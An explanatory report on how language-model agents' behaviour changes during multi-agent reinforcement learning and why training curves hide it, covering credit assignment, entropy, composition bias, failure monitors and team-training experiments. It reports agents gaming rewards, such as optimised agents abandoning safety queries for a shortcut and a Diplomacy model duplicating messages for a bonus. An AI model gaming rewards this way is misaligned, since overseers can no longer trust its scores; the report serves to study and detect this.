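# Tracking how language-model agents change during long multi-agent reinforcement learning

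## What changes during training, and why it is hard to see

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and conquest. The model's score improved over one training run. Better planning, more persuasive negotiation or a loophole in the scoring rules could each explain the improvement, so someone has to find out what the model now does differently.

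In multi-agent reinforcement learning, developers train language-model agents alongside other agents. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it acts as an agent when that text has effects, such as sending a message to another player, calling a software tool, or making a move on a board. Developers specify which outcomes earn reward, the agent makes many attempts, and training makes whatever behavior preceded high scores more likely. Because developers don't specify the behavior itself, they have to observe the agent to find out what it has learned to do.

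### How reinforcement learning changes a model

Training changes a *policy*, the model viewed as a rule for choosing actions given everything the agent has seen so far. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle, which repeats in rounds called training steps. The current policy plays through a batch of episodes, and the software records each one as a trajectory containing the agent's observations, written reasoning, messages, tool calls and outcome. A scoring rule assigns each trajectory a number called the return. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring trajectories more probable and low-scoring ones less. At intervals, the developers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and test it. The updated policy plays the next batch. Because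 it makes different choices, it encounters different situations, and the next update uses the resulting trajectories.

How much should one trajectory count? Raw returns are a poor guide, since some starting positions are easier than others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm on which several multi-agent systems build, compares each trajectory with others from the same starting conditions. The advantage of trajectory *i* in a group of *K* is its return minus the group's mean return:

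A_i = R_i − (R_1 + … + R_K) / K

If four trajectories have returns of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the mean is 2 and the advantages are +2, 0, −1 and −1. The update raises the probability of the trajectory that returned 4, lowers the probability of the two that returned 1, and has no direct effect on the one that returned 2, although it scored higher than half the group. Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, here about 1.22, to put groups with wide and narrow spreads on a common scale. The advantages then become roughly +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Yan and colleagues only subtract the mean. Each of their groups contains 16 games with the same random seed for the other players. Since the policy may have changed slightly by the time an update uses a trajectory, their objective also multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the trajectory's probability under the new policy to its probability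 under the policy that produced it.

The calculation uses only a trajectory's total reward. If the game that returned 4 contained a clever alliance, a lie and a verbal tic, the update makes all of them more likely. If every game in a group returns the same number, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group, however differently the agent played. Some recipes add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence (how far one model's output probabilities differ from another's). Yan and colleagues used no such penalty. Neither did Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, a study of small teams of models that solve mathematics and programming problems, so neither objective had an explicit term to keep the model near its starting behaviour.

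### Who is learning

"Multi-agent training" covers three arrangements, and the same change in the transcripts means something different in each.

Sometimes one model learns while the agents around it stay fixed. Zeng and colleagues mention two examples. AggLM trains a model to combine candidate solutions from a frozen generator, and Kimi K2.5's developers froze its sub-agents to avoid instability and confusion over which agent deserved credit. When the partners are fixed, a lasting change in the transcripts must start with the learner, though the partners may act differently in response. For example, a frozen opponent that keeps its promises to honest players will break more promises if the learner begins to lie.

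In other systems, several models learn at once, each with its own weights. An observer who compares the games at step 50 with the games at step 200 is therefore comparing two groups in which every model has changed.

The remaining arrangement puts copies of one model into different roles. A single set of weights may write a solution, criticise it and deliver the final answer. In self-play, a model plays against current or earlier copies of itself. An update driven by one role can also change behaviour in the others, so a critic may become terse because training rewarded the writer for being terse. Actual systems mix these designs. Zeng and colleagues compare one policy for all roles with one policy per type of role. In the second setup, three parallel "voters" still share one set of trainable weights, while the "aggregator" that reads their answers has its own.

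### Long episodes and long runs

Researchers use "long-horizon" to describe episodes with many decisions before the outcome is known, but the term is easily taken to mean training that runs for many steps. Either can be long while the other is short. A Diplomacy game in Yan and colleagues' set-up lasts ten phases with up to 40 turns in each, so an agent may take hundreds of turns before the game ends, but the run had only 25 training steps. In one of Zeng and colleagues' workflows, a generator gets at most three turns at a mathematics problem, but they searched up to 300 training steps for the best checkpoint and tracked declines in accuracy after it.

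Long episodes make each trajectory hard to read and its outcome hard to trace to a decision. Behaviour can also change repeatedly during a long training run. A habit might appear at step 40 and be gone by step 200, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss it. A method that works for long episodes may not work for long training runs, and vice versa.

### Why the reward curve is not enough

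Different strategies can earn the same reward. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which the difference between them is measurable. Two agents each own a case with several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the partner can identify the unsafe option. To do so, it must make a query, accepting a small penalty and giving up the chance of a private reward. It can then post a warning. The agents are meant to succeed by querying and warning each other. Malenfant used an optimiser to rewrite the instructions of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the game's score. This changed the prompt but not the weights, so it is an analogue of reinforcement learning, not a case of it. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the use of queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

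The agents had stopped asking because the unsafe option in this version of the game was always the one with the highest visible value, and their new instructions relied on this pattern. The scoring formula also gave them a strong incentive not to ask, since a team that asks, warns and succeeds scores 0.55, while a team that avoids the danger without asking can score 1.0. When Malenfant kept the instructions but changed which options were unsafe, success dropped to 12.5% in one test and to zero in another. Someone who had seen only the earlier success rate would have thought the team was learning to cooperate.

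Behaviour can also change while the reward stays flat. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found that, in single-agent training on software tasks, conversations and reasoning kept getting longer after the reward had plateaued. On held-out tasks, average thinking per attempt rose from 30.3 tokens before training to 65.4 after it.

Multi-agent training adds a difficulty that single-agent training lacks, because each agent's environment includes the other agents and changes as they learn. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a predator that must choose its actions while the prey switches strategies. The predator's best action depends on what the prey does, and the prey may be adapting to the predator. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026)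 notes that the same action in the same observed state can yield a different distribution of rewards and next states.

Agent *i*'s expected return, J_i(π_i, π_−i), depends on its own policy π_i and everyone else's policies π_−i. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that J_i may change while π_i stays the same, because π_−i has changed. Suppose an agent in a bidding game always opens with a bluff that wins ten coins if the opponent believes it and nothing otherwise. If the opponent believes it four times in five, the agent wins eight coins on average. Once the opponent has learned to believe it only one time in five, the average drops to two and the reward curve falls, even though the agent's policy has not changed. Conversely, two rivals that improve at the same pace can hold each other at a 50% win rate throughout, so the curve stays flat while both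 learn a great deal. Distinguishing a change in the agent from a change in its opponents requires tests designed for that purpose.

An outcome reward also doesn't show which agents, or which steps in a single agent's trajectory, contributed to the outcome. This is the credit assignment problem. Zeng and colleagues give every role in a team the same reward. Suppose three voters answer a problem, two correctly, and the aggregator goes with the majority. The mistaken voter is rewarded too, and if the episode did better than its group, the update makes the mistaken reasoning more probable. Zeng and colleagues call such outputs "rewarded but wrong".

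Plain GRPO gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes an example in which dozens of correct actions receive the same penalty as a wrong tool call at turn 3. Some finer-grained methods estimate the contribution of individual turns. Others scale each agent's advantages by that agent's own reward statistics, which stabilizes training but does not identify which agent was responsible for the result. Only four of the survey's 56 core methods are specifically multi-agent.

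People who read transcripts face the same problem, and Zhang's survey includes a proof that a written log may not resolve it. To put the argument in terms of warnings, suppose an agent sends a warning exactly when a hidden fault is present, which happens in half of the episodes, and the team always succeeds. One possibility is that the warnings rescued the faulty episodes and would have done no harm in the others, so always warning raises the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with never warning. Another is that the fault was harmless and a false warning would have ruined the episodes without it, so always warning lowers the rate by the same amount. The logs are identical in both cases. Telling them apart requires either restoring the state before the warning and replaying the episode without it, or adding assumptions from outside the log.

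The volume of text also makes changes hard to see. Yan and colleagues' two runs produced 6,400 trajectories of about 50,000 tokens each, or 320 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 16,000 hours, or eight working years, to read the output of an experiment that cost about $30,000 to train. By Zhang's figures, agents that repair software can produce 500,000 tokens or more in one trajectory. Reading excerpts is of limited help, because much of what matters in a negotiation depends on how distant passages relate. Someone who reads only a promise, or only the attack three phases later, would not see that the promise was broken.

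Sampling whole trajectories preserves those relations, but it fails for rare behaviour. Each step of the Diplomacy run yielded 128 trajectories. If trajectories are independent and 1% contain some behaviour, more than a quarter of such batches will have no instance of it, and a doubling to 2% will be hard to see from one step to the next. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 trajectories, an observer needs about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Ordinary testing has the same problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model may respond safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests.

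It would help to produce rare behaviour on demand without distorting it. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested methods for doing this on a single small model. They first generated a billion responses and labelled them for simple properties such as profanity, some as rare as about one in 100,000, to get genuine examples for comparison. Prompting the model towards the behaviour was efficient, but the results differed considerably from natural examples. Fine-tuning on genuine examples came closer, but was so inefficient that it largely defeated the purpose. No method was both efficient and faithful. The responses were also at most 50 tokens long, a thousandth of the length of a Diplomacy trajectory.

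Observers often don't know in advance which behaviour to look for, although the discussion so far assumes they do. In the Diplomacy run, the scoring rule gave a small bonus for each message, and the model began sending duplicates. A careful reader of the rule might have thought to check for that. But the model also began writing duplicate entries in its diary, which brought no reward. Yan and colleagues first found the duplicate messages using a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a few active units, many of which can be read as concepts), then noticed the diary entries while examining those messages by hand. An open-ended search of this kind can produce many false positives. Anyone who checks 1,000 candidate behaviours at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 50 to pass even if nothing has changed.

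### Detecting, describing and explaining a shift

A *behavioural shift* is a change between checkpoints in how often an agent does some stated thing under stated conditions. For example, a model playing the same six opponents might more often attack a power within two phases of promising it peace. Two people could count those attacks and compare results, which they couldn't do with a claim like "the model has become more cunning". In multi-agent work the conditions have to include the other agents, or the count will mix changes in the agent with changes in the others.

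Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, give a formal version. Let M_0, M_1, …, M_T be successive versions of a model and let B(M_t) be the measured rate of the behaviour in version *t*. A shift occurs at *t* if

|B(M_t) − B(M_{t−1})| > ε,

where ε is a threshold fixed to suit the measure and its use. In their example, three versions of a medical assistant advise users to call for urgent help in 85%, 90% and 20% of the emergencies in a fixed set of prompts. With a threshold of ten percentage points, the first change is too small to count and the second is a shift. Applied to a training run with many checkpoints, the definition needs some care. A rate that climbs by two points at each of 30 checkpoints never crosses the threshold between neighbours, though it has risen by 60 points overall, so the comparison must also span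 longer intervals.

*Detection* means establishing that a rate has changed, which requires a measurement, a comparison under the same conditions and an allowance for chance. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a sequential hypothesis test, which examines outputs as they arrive, controls the rate of false alarms and lets the user set how much change to tolerate. In trials on toxicity and translation quality, the test detected changes using hundreds of prompts. It requires a score for the behaviour of interest, and a general performance measure is not a substitute. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, a survey of methods for monitoring changing data, warn that tracking a model's loss (its prediction error) reveals only the changes that affect the loss. Similarly,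 a reward curve reveals only the changes that affect reward.

*Description* means stating what the change consists of, in terms that another reader could apply to new transcripts. For the single-agent run in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, a language model compared 30 pairs of attempts at the same tasks, one from before training and one from after, and tagged the differences. It tagged more tool calls after training in 73% of the pairs and longer attempts in 53%. Terms vary in this area, and Hinder and colleagues use "drift explanation" for a detailed, human-readable account of what happened, which this report calls description.

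*Explanation* identifies the cause of a change, which requires more than a good description or a correlation with training step. Possible causes in a multi-agent run include a term in the reward, a change in the opponents, a bug in the environment and a side effect of the optimiser. Ciaperoni and colleagues ask for placebo controls, to rule out changes that any further training would have brought, and for interventions that alter the suspected cause, to check whether the behaviour changes too.

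Malenfant's game shows that researchers can detect and describe a change without being able to fully explain it. Queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%, which reveals a shift in behaviour. Agents now avoid the option with the highest visible value without asking, and tests with altered dangers confirm that the optimised instructions depend on this rule. The reason the optimisation produced the rule is less certain. Malenfant also built an optimiser that trains on pairs of cases with the same visible text but different hidden dangers, and agents trained with it kept asking and warning. This suggests that the shortcut came from the regularity in the original cases. But the alternative optimiser also assigned credit differently and used different criteria to choose among candidate instructions, so the comparison cannot isolate the regularity as the cause.

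## What training curves show and what they hide

The easiest way to look for a behavioural shift is to check the log that training software writes at every step. It usually records the mean reward, the policy entropy, the KL divergence from an earlier model, the length of the trajectories and the rate of faulty tool calls. Some developers also log how often the model solves a task at least once in several attempts. Developers can get these numbers without reading transcripts, and a sudden jump shows them which checkpoints to examine. But each number is an average over a whole batch, so the other curves have the same weaknesses as the reward curve.

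### Entropy and KL divergence

Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

H(p) = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over all tokens *v*. If a second model assigns the probabilities *q* after the same preceding text, the KL divergence of the first model from the second is:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

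Training logs usually give the average of each quantity over the tokens that the model generated.

Suppose an agent has been offered an alliance by another player, and its next token can only be "accept" or "refuse". Before training, each has a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is 0.693 (using natural logarithms). Training then raises the probability of "accept" to 0.9. The entropy falls to 0.325, and the KL divergence from the original model is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368. Both values would be the same if training had raised "refuse" to 0.9 instead, so they don't show whether the agent accepts nine offers in ten or refuses nine in ten. The KL divergence between those two trained models is 1.758, which is a good reason to compare checkpoints with each other as well as with the starting model.

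Averaging KL divergence over tokens can hide a change in an important decision. In a trajectory of 50,000 tokens, a complete reversal at the one token that settles whether to accept adds only about 0.00004 to the average. Using bullet points more often affects many more tokens and may add far more. Small shifts also accumulate over a long episode. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found this for single agents working at a command line in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* The untrained model gave the trained agent's actions a mean negative log-probability of 12.20, compared with 10.25 for the untrained model's own actions (lower means more expected), so the individual actions were only slightly unusual. But over whole successful trajectories, including reasoning, the trained model's log-probability was about 228 higher than the untrained model's.

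Both averages also depend on which situations the agent encounters, and in multi-agent training the other agents influence those situations. Suppose an agent's entropy is 0.1 on routine moves and 0.6 in negotiations. If its opponents start negotiating more, and negotiation rises from 20% to 60% of its tokens, its average entropy rises from 0.2 to 0.4 even though its policy hasn't changed.

KL divergence is better at catching an abrupt breakdown. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained two small models, again as single agents, to call software tools. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, reward dropped suddenly while the KL divergence spiked and stayed high. These curves showed when the model broke down but not what had gone wrong. In the transcripts, fragments of tool-call markup leaked into ordinary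 replies, and later the model produced little except a marker opening a tool call, followed immediately by one ending the turn. Although reward was near zero, Hao and colleagues argue that the ability to use tools survived, because models trained by reinforcement learning alone held up fairly well when the test used a different format for tool calls.

### Length, tool errors and repeated attempts

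*K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on a family of six open models, gives detailed curves for larger agents. For the largest model, the team trained separate single-agent "experts", each on one kind of work. The knowledge-work expert reads documents and builds files in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. During training, its trajectories grew from 27,100 to 35,900 tokens while the number of turns fell from 20.0 to 14.1, so the average turn became almost twice as long. A length curve alone would not have shown the drop in turns. The search expert's trajectories grew from 53,700 to 62,000 tokens, but only about 1,000 of the added tokens were written by the model. The rest came from its tools, so this curve is not evidence of longer reasoning.

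A tool-error rate is closer to a behavioural measure because it counts something specific. *K2-Horizon* measures the share of trajectories with at least one call that the software cannot parse or that names a tool that does not exist. For the knowledge-work expert, this rate fell from 32.2% to 0.10%, with almost all of the drop in the first 30 steps. The rate does not detect well-formed calls made for bad reasons. In a team of agents, it also needs to be split by role, because one agent's improvement may mask another's decline.

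Another common measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. With *n* recorded attempts, of which *c* are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the record are all wrong. If 2 of 32 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 6%, pass@8 is 44% and pass@32 is 100%. A rise in pass@1 with no rise in pass@32 means that the model has become more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally. A rise in pass@32 means that it now solves tasks on which every attempt used to fail.

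For the knowledge-work expert, pass@1 rose from 73.3% to 89.3% and pass@32 from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the gain came from solving tasks more reliably, but the share of tasks that no attempt solved also fell, from 9.3% to 1.9%. These figures come from successive bins of 250 task groups, so the early and late values may cover different tasks. An attempt counts as correct once its score passes 0.5, so the figures don't show changes above that threshold. Like the reward, pass@k gives the same credit to an honest solution and one that exploits a flaw in the scorer.

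### Three curves that mislead

Developers often subtract penalties for sloppy behaviour from the task score, so a plot of the resulting reward mixes the two. The knowledge-work expert's optimised reward, which included penalties for bad tool calls, rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, a gain of 21.3 percentage points. Its base reward, the task score alone, rose from 69.3% to 80.3%, a gain of 11.0 points. The other 10.3 points, about half of the optimised gain, came from avoiding penalties. The agent learned to do that as well as to do the work better, but the optimised curve alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

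The search expert's base reward rose from 55.4% to 61.8%, but this gain depends on how unfinished episodes are scored. The plotted average excludes episodes that reached the context limit, the maximum amount of text the model can take in, and their share grew from 14.3% to 22.4%. If each of them counts as zero, the reward rises only from 47.6% to 47.9%. *K2-Horizon* notes that the runs do not establish whether zero is the right score. The choice makes no material difference for the other agentic experts.

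Zhu and colleagues found a case where a rising reward curve hid a decline in the code written at each step. On DeepCoder-MT, where a single agent writes code over several turns, the trajectory reward rose by 0.331 during training. They also measured the share of unit tests that the code passed at each step, which was not used in training, and this fell by 0.097.

An average step score could fall because the trained agent reaches harder situations. To check this, Zhu and colleagues took intermediate states from both models' trajectories and sampled 16 actions from each model in every state. The trained model had the better average on only 46.8% of the DeepCoder-MT states. These scores may undervalue some steps, since a draft that fails its tests can still help find a bug. FrozenLake avoids this problem because it is a grid-navigation game small enough to compute the exact value of every move,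 and there the trained model was better on only 42.8% of states. The trained model's advantage was in recovering from mistakes. After the experimenters inserted a wrong action, it chose the better next step in 67.3% of DeepCoder-MT cases and 65.7% of FrozenLake cases.

An agent that recovers well from mistakes needs enough turns to do so. With a quarter of the usual turns on DeepCoder-MT, the trained four-billion-parameter model solved 29.2% of tasks within eight attempts, while the untrained model solved 34.0%. With all the turns, the trained model solved 59.0% and the untrained model 48.3%. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit at random during training, the trained model solved 38.1% with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with all of them, and the step score no longer declined. The original reward curve, recorded at one generous limit, did not show this dependence on the number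 of turns.

### Composition bias

Some trajectories take much longer to finish than others, and waiting for the slowest leaves hardware idle. The K2 Team therefore let its agents generate continuously and built each training batch from whatever trajectories had finished. *K2-Horizon* notes that long trajectories finish later and so count towards later versions of the weights. The mix of trajectories in a batch can then change even if the agent does not, which is called composition bias.

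Suppose the weights never change. In every interval, the system starts 50 short episodes of 10,000 tokens, which finish in the same interval, and 50 long ones of 50,000 tokens, which finish two intervals later. The first two batches of finished episodes contain only short ones, so the mean length is 10,000 tokens. From the third batch on, each contains 50 short and 50 long episodes, so the mean triples to 30,000. If the agent succeeds in 80% of the short episodes and 40% of the long ones, the reward curve also falls from 80% to 60%. An observer might conclude that training had made the agent wordier and less capable.

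The effect continues after the opening batches. The K2 system loads new weights into episodes already under way, so the early turns of a trajectory may come from an older policy than the later ones. A sudden change in behaviour would then look gradual. The system also discards any trajectory containing text generated by weights more than five versions old, which is most likely to remove the longest episodes. *K2-Horizon* does not estimate the size of the bias and cautions that its length trends describe the batches and may differ from any change on a given task. A direct check is to run saved checkpoints on the same tasks and wait for every episode to finish.

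### Cyclical entropy eruption

In single-turn reasoning tasks such as mathematics, entropy typically falls early in training and stays low. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) report a different pattern in single agents that act over many turns. They trained models of one to seven billion parameters on AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They used GRPO and a variant, GiGPO, that also assigns credit to individual steps. Entropy fell, then rose sharply, subsided, and rose again.

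The initial fall coincided with a sharp rise in validly formatted actions, as the models learned to call their tools. During the eruptions, reward often stalled or dropped. Li and colleagues examined 1,024 trajectories at each of several checkpoints and found that the agents repeated more of their own sentences and more often selected product attributes that did not appear on the page.

Their explanation begins with the observation that correct and incorrect trajectories in these tasks have very similar internal representations, so an update that makes one less likely can drag down the other. Let g_i be the gradient of trajectory *i*'s log-probability, the direction in weight space that raises it fastest, and let A_j be the advantage of trajectory *j*. A small update changes the log-probability of trajectory *i* in proportion to

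Σ_j A_j ⟨g_i, g_j⟩,

where the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two gradients are large and point the same way. Take a correct trajectory with an advantage of +1 and an incorrect one with −1. If the correct trajectory's gradient has an inner product of 1 with itself and 1.5 with the other's, the sum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the correct trajectory becomes *less* likely although it earned the higher reward. When this happens to the outputs that were most probable, the distribution flattens and entropy rises. The agent then samples more varied trajectories, which resemble each other less and interfere less. Training can again favour the correct ones, until the policy has narrowed enough for the interference to return.

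Measurements support several links in this chain. The log-probability of correct trajectories fell during training, and on WebShop the incorrect trajectories interfered more strongly just before an eruption than just after it. As a remedy, Li and colleagues tested SEAL (Separation-Enhanced Agent Learning), which adds a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal representations whether a token belongs to a correct trajectory. Training with this classifier pushes the representations of correct and incorrect trajectories apart. SEAL reduced the eruptions and raised the average score in all eight combinations of model and algorithm on both benchmarks. WebShop success rose from 76.95% to 80.08% for the seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and from zero to 79.69% for a one-billion-parameter model whose training had collapsed. The improvement fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't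 prove it, since an extra training objective may stabilise a model in other ways.

Sentence duplication often persisted after entropy had come back down, and sometimes increased. Li and colleagues attribute this to the rewards that repetitive trajectories received when they still reached the right answer. Someone watching the log therefore can't take a return to normal entropy as evidence that behaviour has returned to normal.

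### Predicting failure from the log

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers could use training logs to predict that a run is about to fail. They used public training runs, which include pretraining and fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. They counted a run as failed if its KL divergence blew up, its reward collapsed, its loss jumped without recovering, or its metrics stopped being finite numbers. They drew 100 failed runs and matched each with two healthy runs from the same source.

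One experiment measured how well monitors could rank runs by risk shortly before the failure. Each monitor scored a run's risk of failing from a stretch of log that covered 10% of the run's planned length and ended some way before the failure point. The experiment used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failing run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, if two failing runs score 0.8 and 0.4 and two healthy runs score 0.5 and 0.3, the failing run scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

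When the stretch of curve ended 10% of the planned length before the failure, 258 runs had enough data to use. The best language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.67 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.74). Boosted trees, a conventional statistical method applied to features of the curves, scored 0.65 (0.57 to 0.72), so the intervals overlap heavily. When the stretch ended only 2% before the failure, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. Monitors that only extrapolated the curve did no better than chance.

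A good ranking is not enough to decide when to stop a run, so Zhao and colleagues tested monitors in a separate online experiment on all 300 runs. Each monitor checked a run at up to four points, using everything logged so far, and could raise one alarm per run. They set the thresholds to allow one false alarm for every five healthy runs. At that false-alarm rate, boosted trees caught 41% of the failures and GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36%. A simple threshold on KL divergence caught 51%, but the comparison favors it because 38 of the 100 failures were defined by KL divergence.

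False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than these figures suggest, because failures would be rarer than in the test, where a third of the runs failed. If 5% of a laboratory's 1,000 runs failed, a monitor that catches 41% of failures and stops one healthy run in five would raise about 20 correct alarms and 190 false ones.

A run can teach unwanted behaviour without failing. Malenfant's agents stopped asking for warnings as their success rate rose, and none of the failure criteria would have flagged them. A numerical error can also ruin a run in which the agent was behaving well. The AUROC of 0.67 is for predicting training breakdowns, and it doesn't show how well a log could predict deception, collusion or reward hacking.

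### Making checkpoints comparable

Training batches change from step to step, so testing saved checkpoints separately under the same conditions gives a more reliable comparison. Zhang and colleagues require comparable conditions for weighing a checkpoint's gains against its regressions, and they ask whether a measured gain can be reproduced and attributed to the change being tested.

An evaluator must test every checkpoint with the same prompts, including the tool descriptions and the limits on turns and text. The K2 Team varied tool names and instructions during training to stop its agents from relying on one wording, so an evaluator has to save one set of wordings and use it throughout. The turn limit matters especially because the DeepCoder-MT results reverse when it is short. In a multi-agent test, the other agents must also be the same saved copies each time.

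Decoding settings, which govern how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities, can hide a behaviour or bring it out. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. An agent that refuses an offer with probability 0.1 at temperature 1 refuses with probability about 0.012 at temperature 0.5, and never refuses if the software always picks the most likely token. If two checkpoints run at different temperatures, the difference in their behaviour may be due entirely to temperature.

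The surrounding software can have a similar effect. In one K2 evaluation, the display of a flight-booking tool omitted the names of some required fields, which the model sometimes guessed wrongly. Correcting the display raised accuracy on a tool-use benchmark from 74.65% to 76.98%. If the correction had been made between the evaluations of two checkpoints, the gain would have looked like learning. Evaluators therefore need to keep the software version the same, or rerun the old checkpoints whenever it changes.

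Finally, the samples have to be large enough for the change of interest. If a behaviour appears in proportions p_1 and p_2 of two independent samples of *n* trajectories each, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√[(p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)) / n].

If two checkpoints have rates of 20% and 30%, measured on 128 trajectories each, the standard error of the difference is 5.4 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference is then 10 ± 10.5 points, which includes zero. With 512 trajectories per checkpoint, the margin shrinks to about 5.3 points. Repeated attempts at one task tend to resemble each other, so 512 attempts spread over 16 tasks provide less information than one attempt at each of 512 tasks. Comparing the checkpoints task by task on the same tasks removes some of the noise.

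## Experiments on teams of language models trained together

Tests of saved checkpoints can show that a team of agents has changed without showing which member did. Zeng and colleagues studied this in a grid of 36 training runs, which they call cells. Each cell combines one of three workflows (fixed ways of dividing a problem among several calls to a model), one of three sizes of the open model Qwen3 (0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters), either mathematics or programming, and either shared or separate weights. They trained each cell with only one random seed, so the grid does not show how much results would vary across repeated runs.

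Training updates only adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters attached to a frozen base model. The team has either one adapter for all roles (shared weights) or one for each type of role (separate weights). In each training step, the team attempts 64 problems eight times each, and every role receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each response to a mathematics problem is cut off at 5,120 tokens, and this cap influenced much of what the agents learned.

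### One problem, three workflows

In the evaluator-optimizer workflow, a generator writes a solution to a mathematics problem, then an evaluator returns a verdict with comments. Unless the verdict is "correct", the generator gets another turn, up to a total of three. For example, the correct answer might be 42, and the generator might reach the cap on its first turn before stating an answer. If it reaches 42 on the second turn and the evaluator accepts, every output in the episode earns 1, including the unfinished first attempt.

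In the voting workflow, three copies of the generator work independently as voters, and an aggregator reads all three responses and gives the final answer. For example, if the voters answer 42, 42 and 36, the aggregator answers 42.

In the orchestrator-workers workflow, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write candidate solutions, and a synthesizer writes the final answer. The synthesizer may copy a worker's answer or work out its own, so the team can reach the correct answer even when all three workers fail.

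The table shows the 1.7-billion-parameter model's percentage accuracy on 1,412 mathematics problems kept out of training. For each run, Zeng and colleagues used the best checkpoint from the first 300 training steps. The last column shows a control in which they trained one model to answer alone and then used it in every role of the workflow.

| Workflow | Untrained | Separate weights | Shared weights | Model trained alone, in every role |
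|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator-optimizer | 28.7 | 57.6 | 50.5 | 48.4 |
| Voting | 31.2 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| Orchestrator-workers | 32.1 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 58.5 |

Without any workflow, a single response from the model was right 25.9% of the time before training and 49.9% after single-agent training.

Training improved on the untrained workflow in all 36 cells, but that doesn't mean the agents benefited from training together. In the orchestrator-workers workflow, a control model that had never trained in a team scored 58.5%, three points more than the team with separate weights. In the voting workflow, the gap was 0.7 points, below the study's two-point threshold for noise. Only the evaluator-optimizer workflow with separate weights beat the control, in mathematics at all three model sizes and in programming at the two smaller ones.

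Even there, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained alone scored 57.4% with a single response when the cap was 10,240 tokens, almost the same as the jointly trained team's 57.6%. It used about 4,000 tokens per problem, while the team used about 7,500.

### Grading each role separately

The shared reward can't show what each role contributed, so Zeng and colleagues ran saved checkpoints on the validation problems and graded each output on its own answer. In the voting example, this grading would mark two voters right and one wrong, and show that the aggregator chose a correct answer. Across the mathematics checkpoints, about 10% of the voters' outputs, 14% of the generators' first attempts and 16% of the workers' outputs were "rewarded but wrong".

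This grading showed a division of labour in the evaluator-optimizer. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter generator reached the cap on only 3% of first attempts and got 27% right. The evaluator accepted 98% of first attempts, so the extra turns added almost nothing. At the best checkpoint with separate weights, step 260, the generator left 58% of its first attempts unfinished. Only 38% were right, compared with 48% for the model trained alone at the same step, so on this evidence the generator looks worse at maths.

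But when the team's generator finished a first attempt, it was right 89% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained alone. It had learned to finish mainly when its answer was likely to be correct. The evaluator had learned to send unfinished work back, and did so for 99% of the first attempts that were both wrong and unfinished. The generator solved 293 of those 808 problems on a later turn. In this evaluation, the extra turns raised accuracy from 38% to 59%.

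The evaluator had not learned to check mathematics. At the last checkpoint examined, it rejected only 2 of 99 first attempts that were finished but wrong. A simple program can detect an unfinished answer, so Zeng and colleagues removed the evaluator and gave the generator another turn whenever it reached the cap. The team's generator then scored 60.4%, within noise of its score with the trained evaluator. The generator trained alone scored 55.9% under the same rule. The team's generator was therefore better suited to working over several turns, though it used more of them (an average of 1.75 per problem, versus 1.31).

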